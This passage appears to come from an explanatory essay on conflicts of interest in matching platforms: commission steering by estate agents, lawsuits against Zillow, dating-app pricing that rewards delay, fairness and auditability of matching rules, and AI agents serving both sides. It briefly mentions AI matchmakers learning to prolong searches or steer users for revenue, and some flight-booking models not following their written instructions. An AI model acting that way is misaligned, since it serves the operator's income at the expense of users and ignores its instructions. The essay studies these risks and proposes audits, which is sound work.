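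- Patient sellers might choose low commissions and hold out for a high price. The pattern remained when the researchers allowed for the asking price and compared sales by the same owner.
- The homes themselves might be less attractive. The pattern also held when they compared different listings of the same property.

Homes that offered more than 2.5% also did better than homes that offered exactly that, as one would expect if agents were steering buyers toward higher commissions. This is the strongest evidence of steering from any of the three markets, but it measures only the harm to sellers. Buyers presumably missed some homes they would have preferred, but the records don't show which homes agents failed to mention.

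Steering also protects the high commissions that make it profitable. When an agency charged less to compete, other agencies brought fewer buyers to its listings, and it was less likely to grow. The largest agencies were especially reluctant to bring buyers to homes with low commissions, which could explain about 40% of the harm to the sellers of those homes.

Under a 2024 legal settlement, the National Association of Realtors has since stopped its members' listings databases from displaying the commissions offered to buyers' agents. But an AI matchmaker trained on those Massachusetts sales might still rank some homes lower because similar homes attracted fewer buyers. This could happen even if the system had no information about commissions and nobody intended to steer buyers.

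### The cases against Zillow

Property websites add another intermediary. Zillow, the best-known American site, refers buyers to estate agents for a fee, sells rental advertising, and owns a mortgage lender. Several lawsuits concern how these businesses work together.

A made-up example shows why a site might send a buyer to the wrong agent. Two agents, Ana and Bo, each earn $10,000 when they find a buyer a home, and pay the site 30% of it. The site makes another $4,000 if the buyer takes out a mortgage with its lender. Ana persuades half her clients to do so. Bo leaves the choice to clients, and none of them do. The site therefore earns an average of $5,000 from each of Ana's sales and $3,000 from each of Bo's. If Ana finds homes for 10 in every 100 buyers and Bo for 15, the site makes $50,000 by sending 100 buyers to Ana and $45,000 by sending them to Bo, even though Bo is 50% more likely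 to find them a home.

Homebuyers similarly alleged in a consolidated case that Zillow steered them to affiliated agents and to Zillow Home Loans. *Zillow wins dismissal of RESPA claims in Flex referrals case* (Han, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal judge dismissed their claims under RESPA, the law against kickbacks in home sales. The judge held that they couldn't sue because they hadn't paid the alleged referral fees, and found that their racketeering claims lacked enough detail.

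That reasoning shows why it is hard to protect the side that doesn't pay. A buyer sent to a worse agent may be harmed, but the fee passes between the agent and the site. Buyers may indirectly pay some of the fee if it keeps commissions and house prices higher, but that is much harder to prove than a direct payment.

Estate agents, who do pay the fees, have got further in court. Law360's *Zillow Must Face Realtors' Antitrust Suit Over Referral Terms* reports that a federal judge in Washington state refused to dismiss their proposed class action in late September 2026. The agents accuse Zillow of making them buy its software and steer clients towards its home loans in order to receive referrals. The judge decided only that they had adequately alleged having "no choice", so they still have to prove their claims. Mortgage Professional's *Supreme Court won't rescue Zillow from iBuying investor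 suit* (2026) reports that a shareholder case over Zillow Offers is also going ahead, but that case concerns investors rather than agents.

The Federal Trade Commission's case was about competition for rental advertising. In February 2025 Zillow agreed to pay its rival Redfin $100 million, along with other compensation. In return, according to the FTC, Redfin would close its own rental listings business, show only Zillow's apartment listings, and stay out of the market for up to nine years. A renter who distrusted Zillow's listings and turned to Redfin would have found the same apartments there, and landlords would have had one fewer place to advertise.

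The FTC and five states settled with Zillow and Redfin in August 2026 (Veiga, 2026, *Zillow and Redfin resolve litigation over deal FTC claims suppresses rental listings*). Under the proposed order, Redfin must restart its own rental business and hire enough staff to run it within six months of the order becoming final, or face penalties. It can keep showing Zillow's listings and can also look for others. Both companies maintained that the original deal was good for renters and landlords. In July the judge had declined to decide before trial whether it broke the law (Law360, *FTC Can't Get Zillow-Redfin Deal Held Illegal Before Trial*), so no court has ruled on that question.

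Zillow also depends on others for its listings. Claims Journal's *Zillow Loses Antitrust Battle Over Chicago Area Listing Feed* (2026) reports that in September Zillow lost an attempt to force the largest provider of property listings in Illinois to share its data with Zillow. A home can therefore be missing from a site because the owner of the data withheld it or because the site ranked it low, and a buyer can't tell which from the results.

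### Delay, steering and haste

The three markets differ in who usually pays, and the likely distortion differs with it.

| | Dating apps | Job platforms | Property sales and rentals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually pays | People looking for a partner | Employers | Sellers, landlords and estate agents |
| What they pay for | Each further week or month, and extras | Posts, clicks, applications, messages or hires | Adverts, referrals or a completed sale |
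| Likely distortion | Delay | Steering towards employers who pay more or hire more often | Steering by commission, and haste |
| Evidence that it happens | Models and indirect signs | Trials in which activity and hires diverge | Sales records that show both |

How a platform charges matters more than which market it is in. Landlords who pay monthly for an advert, and employers who pay monthly to search for candidates, are in the same position as dating subscribers, because the site earns more if the search takes longer. The site has less reason to delay if the customer has other flats or jobs to fill and would take them elsewhere after a slow result.

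Steering and delay can also occur together. A dating app that promotes paying members may show a subscriber less suitable people and lengthen the search. With a success fee, steering occurs with haste instead, because an agent who shows a buyer a high-commission home first also hopes the buyer will stop there.

The evidence is best for housing, partly because the records are detailed. Every Massachusetts listing included a commission, a date and, if the home sold, a price. Agents also sell their own homes, so researchers can see how they behave when they keep almost all of the gain. Dating has no equivalent because the company never looks for a partner for itself.

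## What a matchmaker designed for its participants would require

### A goal measured after people leave

To aim for lasting matches, a matchmaker would need to learn what happened to people after they left, including those who left without a partner. The live dating trials didn't record this.

The simplest way to learn whether people found partners through the app is to ask them. When someone deletes it, the company could ask permission to email them that one question six months later. It would not need access to anyone's location or messages. People who want privacy could toss a coin before answering, say yes if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. If 60% say yes, about 50 points come from people who got heads and the other 10 from the half who told the truth, so about 20% have partners they met on the app. Nobody can tell what one person's yes means, but the company needs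 six times as many answers to get the same precision as it would if everyone answered directly.

Many people won't reply. Suppose 100 people leave, 40 answer, and 20 of those have partners. The total with partners could be anywhere from 20 to 80. If the company picks ten of the 60 who didn't answer at random, pays them enough that they all reply, and finds that three have partners, its best estimate is that 18 of the 60 do, for a total of 38. Sweden's public employment service avoided this problem by using official employment records, but no comparable record exists for couples.

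An outside body could send the questions and publish the results. It would learn most by comparing two algorithms on randomly chosen users of the same app, because different apps attract different people. The answers would come too late to guide daily recommendations. The matchmaker would still have to rely on early signs, such as long conversations, and keep checking that these signs predict lasting matches. A company could also raise its success rate by neglecting people who are hard to match.

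### Sharing out the introductions

*Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (Tomita and Yokoyama, 2026) addresses that neglect by multiplying users' expected matches instead of adding them. Suppose a platform can give Ben nine expected matches and Carl one, or give them four each. The first option produces more matches in total (10 against 8), but the second has the higher product (16 against 9). Economists call this product Nash social welfare.

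Tomita and Yokoyama also count cases of envy, in which a user would expect more matches if they had another user's places in the recommendation lists. They used estimated preferences for 200 men and 200 women from a Japanese dating platform. Maximizing total matches gave 111 expected matches and 765 cases of envy. Maximizing Nash social welfare gave 90 expected matches and 45 cases of envy.

Matches fell by 19%, a large loss for removing envy that affected only about 1% of the possible pairs of users, although matches also became more evenly spread. In simulations with 75 people on one side and 50 on the other, fairness reduced matches by less than 1% when tastes mostly differed and by 12% when people largely agreed about who was attractive.

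The method can also waste introductions. Raising someone's expected matches from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as raising another person's from 1 to 2, so the platform may keep promoting people whom almost nobody will accept. Users can't see one another's places in the lists, so only an auditor with the lists and the platform's estimates could check for envy.

### Which payments reward delay and which reward haste

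Suppose a platform makes one introduction a month to each customer. Poor introductions lead to a match 10% of the time and well-chosen ones 20%. The platform can also hurry customers into settling for an acceptable partner, which leads to a match half the time, but that match is worth $500 to the customer instead of $1,000. After each failed introduction, one customer in ten gives up. Serving a customer costs the platform $5 a month.

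The table shows the platform's average profit from each customer. For the delayed success fee, 90% of couples are still together after a year, or 40% if the platform hurried them.

| Payment | Poor introductions | Well-chosen introductions | Hurried matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription, $30 a month | $132 | $89 | $45 |
| The same, free after three months | $48 | $49 | $40 |
| $25 per introduction | $105 | $71 | $36 |
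| Contract, $100 in advance | $74 | $82 | $91 |
| Success fee, $150 | $53 | $89 | $127 |
| Success fee, $150, due after a year together | $45 | $79 | $45 |
| Value to the customer before paying | $526 | $714 | $455 |

Ordinary subscriptions and fees per introduction both reward a platform for making poor introductions. A platform that charges per introduction has an incentive to make ten poor ones in a week, while one that sells subscriptions has an incentive to spread them over ten months.

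Capping the subscription removes most of the reward for delay, since a customer who is still searching in the fourth month only costs the platform money. But if serving a customer cost $2 a month instead of $5, poor introductions would again earn the platform the most, and AI is likely to lower that cost. A cap of one month would turn the subscription into a contract.

The contract and the ordinary success fee both reward haste, as they do with estate agents. Cui and Hamilton prove that contracts align interests, but this problem doesn't appear in their model because every partner in it is worth the same. Delaying the success fee is the only arrangement in the table that clearly favours well-chosen introductions.

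A fee that depends on a lasting match is also the hardest to collect, because customers can avoid it by not reporting the match. Customers could instead pay $150 at the start to a third party, which would pass it to the platform if they reported a lasting match and to a charity if they didn't. They would then have no financial reason to lie. However, people who stayed single would also pay, and the platform might offer customers $20 to report a match falsely. An outsider can read the price terms, but would need the company's accounts to compare what it earns from people who find partners with what it earns from those who don't.

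### Who makes the first move

Kanoria and Saban's *Facilitating the Search for Partners on Matching Platforms* studies who should be allowed to make contact. In its model, people must spend effort to learn whether they like a candidate. That effort is worthwhile for someone who has received a proposal, because they can secure the match by accepting, but people who propose waste it if they are refused.

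Suppose moderately more men than women join a dating app. The men do all the proposing, and they expect so many refusals that they hardly look at profiles before writing. Kanoria and Saban find that the platform should stop the larger side from making contact first. Women then choose whom to write to, and a man who receives a message has reason to read the woman's profile carefully and sometimes declines. When he declines, she remains available to other men. The men gain a good deal, and the women lose a little because men occasionally turn them down.

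The model also covers a job market where some workers are visibly better than others. Some employers hold out for the best workers, ignore the rest, and often leave without hiring anyone. The platform can prevent this by letting only employers make contact and by hiding the workers' quality ratings. When looking at candidates takes almost no effort, lower-rated workers can gain substantially without anyone else losing. So an auditor who finds that a platform hides useful information can't assume a bad motive.

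The evidence from real platforms is limited. Kanoria and Saban cite a study of TaskRabbit, which in 2014 stopped having freelancers bid for jobs and had clients contact them instead. Searching became easier and matches rose, but the change was only one part of a redesign. Bumble launched in 2015 with a rule that women write first. The trial of anonymous browsing suggests that such a rule could lose many matches if women don't write more when men can't, because most of the women's matches in the trial began with a man's message.

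An older model by Dorothea Herreiner reaches the opposite conclusion because several people can propose to the same person at once. Suppose there are 100 women and 200 men, and everyone on one side writes to one random person on the other. If the men write, about 87 women receive at least one message and can match. If the women write, only about 79 men do. Kanoria and Saban assume that people answer instantly, which rules out such collisions. Their advice is therefore better suited to a platform that already coordinates introductions than to one where people write to whomever they like.

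Anyone can see a rule about who may make first contact. To check whether it restricts the right side, they also need to know how many men and women there are in each city and age group, since women outnumber men in some of them.

### Deciding who meets whom

*Designing Approximately Optimal Search on Matching Platforms* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2021) gives the platform more control by letting it sort people into types and set how often each type meets each of the others. People can still refuse anyone, and they may leave unmatched if they wait too long.

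Random introductions can be wasteful. If there are 100 types of people and each will marry only its own type, 99 in 100 random introductions are useless. But introducing everyone to their favourites can also do harm, because people with many good options hold out and take up time that others need. The platform sometimes has to restrict one group's choices to benefit everyone else.

Finding the best set of meeting rates is computationally hard, even approximately. Immorlica and colleagues instead construct a simpler plan in three steps.

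1. The platform works out the best plan as if people had to accept whoever it chose.
2. It divides the market into separate groups, each with only one type of person on one side. This loses at most half the benefit.
3. It adjusts the meetings in each group to allow for people's freedom to refuse. This loses at most half of what remains.

The plan therefore achieves at least a quarter of the benefit in the first step. That guarantee is weak by itself, but the plan did substantially better in simulations. The proof assumes that both people in a couple value the match equally, so it doesn't cover cases of one-sided attraction.

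The finding gives some support to apps that show users only a few people, since a platform can severely limit choice and still serve its users fairly well. To check whether a particular app serves its users well despite limiting their choice, we would need its records of who met whom and who accepted.

### Cheating with an innocent explanation

An operator could announce good rules and then break them. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) study an operator who talks to each participant privately. They call a departure from the rules safe if everything each participant observes could also have happened with the operator following the rules. The rules are credible if the operator can't gain from any safe departure.

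One example is a middleman who takes a 10% commission. If the seller asks for $100, the middleman can quote the buyer $130 and keep the extra $30. The seller and the buyer each see what they would have seen from an honest middleman. Similarly, a matchmaker could keep Ann and Ben apart by telling each that the other had declined.

Dianat and Freer (2021), in *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, tested whether people take such opportunities. The highest bidder was supposed to pay the second-highest bid, but the seller could charge anything up to the winner's own bid without the winner knowing. Only three of the 48 sellers never overcharged. Another 23 always overcharged, but only six of them always charged the maximum. On average, sellers took 60% of the extra money available.

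When Dianat and Freer ran the auction without stating any rules, behaviour moved closer to full overcharging, so they attribute the restraint seen when the rules were stated to a dislike of breaking them. This is a reason to publish a matchmaker's rules even if nobody can fully enforce them. But published rules alone won't restrain a ranking algorithm trained to raise revenue, so its designers would have to build in a constraint.

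### What participants can detect together

Participants can learn more by pooling their information. *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2023) measures how many of them might have to do so to prove that an operator broke the rules. Under deferred acceptance, proof can require information from every participant.

Suppose Ann, Beth and Cora apply for three flats. Ann has priority for the first, Beth for the second and Cora for the third, but Ann wants the second, Beth the third and Cora the first. Under deferred acceptance, with the tenants proposing, all three get the flat they want. If the operator instead gives each tenant the flat for which she has priority, Ann and Beth can't prove that it broke the rules, even together. Cora might have wanted the third flat, in which case Beth would have had to take the second and Ann the first. Ruling this out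 takes evidence from all three, and in a similar circle of 1,000 tenants it would take evidence from all 1,000. A breach is much easier to prove when a flat that Ann wanted goes to someone with lower priority, because the two of them have enough evidence.

Under a different procedure, immediate acceptance, two people are enough to prove any breach. Each flat goes permanently to the person with the highest priority among those who ranked it first, and only the flats left over are open to people who ranked them second. But this gives people a reason to lie, because someone who honestly lists a popular flat first may lose a safer one. A designer choosing between the two procedures has to weigh making it safe to rank flats honestly against making the matching easy to audit.

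These problems occur in practice. Grigoryan and Möller cite an official audit in which nearly 6,900 of more than 18,200 admissions to Chicago's public elementary schools failed. Some principals favoured particular families, while others didn't know the rules or made mistakes in the paperwork. In Boston in 2020, a student's tutor discovered an error that the school system's own checks had missed and that had kept applicants out of selective schools.

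Hakimov and Raghavan's *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions* proposes two remedies. Schools publish the minimum score they accepted, so a student with 81 points knows something is wrong if a school with a minimum of 78 turned them down. The system also asks students to name one school at a time, so they learn from each step. Together, these remedies can expose an operator who departs from the promised procedure, without revealing other students' preferences. A laboratory experiment supported both ideas. They could work for public housing that uses points, but dating has no common score, and few people would want an app to publish the minimum score needed to match with them.

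### Finding the people nobody was shown

Participants on a dating app can't tell when the app has left out a candidate, even if they all compare the candidates they were shown, unless they happen to meet that person elsewhere. A regulator would have to check the platform's records of each day's candidates and choices.

The platform could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited them later. An auditor could then inspect a random sample without making anyone's profile public. To check for favouritism, the auditor could rerun Ann's ranking with one fact changed, such as whether Ben pays for a subscription. If Ben falls from second to fortieth when the system treats him as a free user, his payment affected whom Ann saw.

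This test would miss a matchmaker that had learned to prolong searches without using information about payments, as the selfish algorithm in the slot-machine game had. The auditor would also need to know what the system was trained to maximize. It would be better to compare the system's results with those of a second algorithm trained on lasting matches.

### Why one agent can't be fully loyal to both sides

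An auditor also needs a standard for judging the operator. One possibility is a legal duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client. But a matchmaker has clients on both sides, and their interests sometimes conflict.

Suppose a tenant would pay up to $1,200 a month for a flat and the landlord would accept as little as $1,000. If one AI agent advises both and knows both figures, no advice about the rent can be best for both, because every extra dollar for the landlord comes from the tenant. Couples face similar conflicts without money. If Ann tells the matchmaker in confidence that she may move abroad next year, and Ben has said he wants someone who will stay, the matchmaker must either reveal her plans or let Ben meet her without knowing them. Giving each person a separate agent wouldn't remove the conflict, but each agent could protect one person's interests and secrets.

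A shared matchmaker could still owe both sides a narrower duty: to lie to neither, apply the same published rules to both, and never put its own income ahead of their interests. It can do all of this at once because these requirements restrict what the platform does for itself, and don't require it to get the best outcome for both Ann and Ben. Consent to a shared agent protects people less if they have to give it to use the app.

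A regulator would have to test whether the matchmaker kept to this duty. Its written instructions would be poor evidence, since some of the flight-booking models didn't follow theirs.

### Agents that participants choose themselves

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, distinguishes between "bring-your-own" agents, which people take from site to site, and "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform supplies for use on its own site. A bring-your-own agent can compare platforms and has less reason to favour any of them. A bowling-shoe agent is easier to use and has better access to the platform's data, but it may steer people towards whatever suits the platform.

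*Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a published reply by Rothschild, argues that agents supplied by businesses serve the businesses' interests. Rothschild expects the market to move towards agents that consumers control and that communicate directly with businesses' agents. The main obstacle is that large platforms can refuse to deal with outside agents. Shahidi and colleagues report that some sites already block them, partly because an outside agent can use a site's data without helping to pay for it.

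Personal agents could also make better matching procedures practical. Deferred acceptance works best when people rank many candidates, but few have the patience to. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent could build such a list from a conversation and a person's past choices. It could also ask awkward questions on the person's behalf, such as whether an employer offers maternity leave, without revealing who is asking. But if everyone's agent sends 1,000 likes a day, a like will mean very little, so platforms would probably have to limit likes or charge for them.

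An agent that a user chooses may still serve someone else's interests. Shahidi and colleagues expect that companies may give agents away and earn money from advertising, which would move the conflict of interest from the dating app to the company that supplies the agent. The employees in Anthropic's market didn't notice when they had a poor agent, and people using a matchmaker may not either. An independent tester could test agents in practice markets where the best choice is known. Rothschild argues that the fair comparison is with how well people do for themselves, because people often don't know exactly what they want. Even an excellent agent can't recommend someone the platform hides from it.

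### Public, non-profit and cooperative matchmakers

Changing who owns the matchmaker can remove the profit motive. The public job services in Sweden and France also let researchers publish small or disappointing results. The American programme that matches new doctors with hospitals is a non-profit and publishes statistics about each year's match.

But the Chicago schools were public too, so public ownership doesn't remove the need for audits. A public matchmaker may also have aims that its users don't share. A government that runs a dating service to increase marriages has a reason to count weddings, and so to hurry people into them. A public dating service would also hold intimate information about citizens. An independent non-profit could avoid that problem, but it would still need income, and monthly subscriptions would again reward it for delaying matches.

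Users could own the service as a cooperative. Its members would want short searches, but the most successful ones would keep leaving, and those who remained might have little time or experience to run it. Couples who met through the service could stay on as members, since they would know how it worked and no longer be competing for partners. If 60% of members were men, a simple majority could choose rules that favoured men, so men and women might need to vote separately.

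Any new service also has to attract enough people to be useful. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation helps a little by giving people the right to move personal data they have provided from one service to another. European regulators interpret "provided" data as including records of a person's activity, such as likes, but not scores that the company has inferred. Ann could therefore move her answers and photos to a cooperative, but not the platform's estimate of who would like her.

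### What EU law makes platforms explain

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to state in their terms the main criteria their recommendation systems use, why some matter more than others, and how users can change them if the platform allows it. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling. On a dating app, that might mean listing people by distance.

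These duties require a general description of how recommendations are made, but no explanation of each one. An app could say that it considers distance, recent activity and past likes without saying whether it uses them to predict lasting matches or renewed subscriptions. It doesn't have to tell Ann why she saw Carl, or that it passed over Ben. The largest platforms must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to some data, but a dating app with fewer users falls outside those rules, even if it dominates dating in one country.

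The right to move data also doesn't let a new service reach the people who stay behind. If Ann leaves for a cooperative, it can't introduce her to Ben, who is still on the old app. Lawmakers could require large platforms to pass on introductions from smaller ones when both people agree, much as phone companies connect calls to each other's customers.
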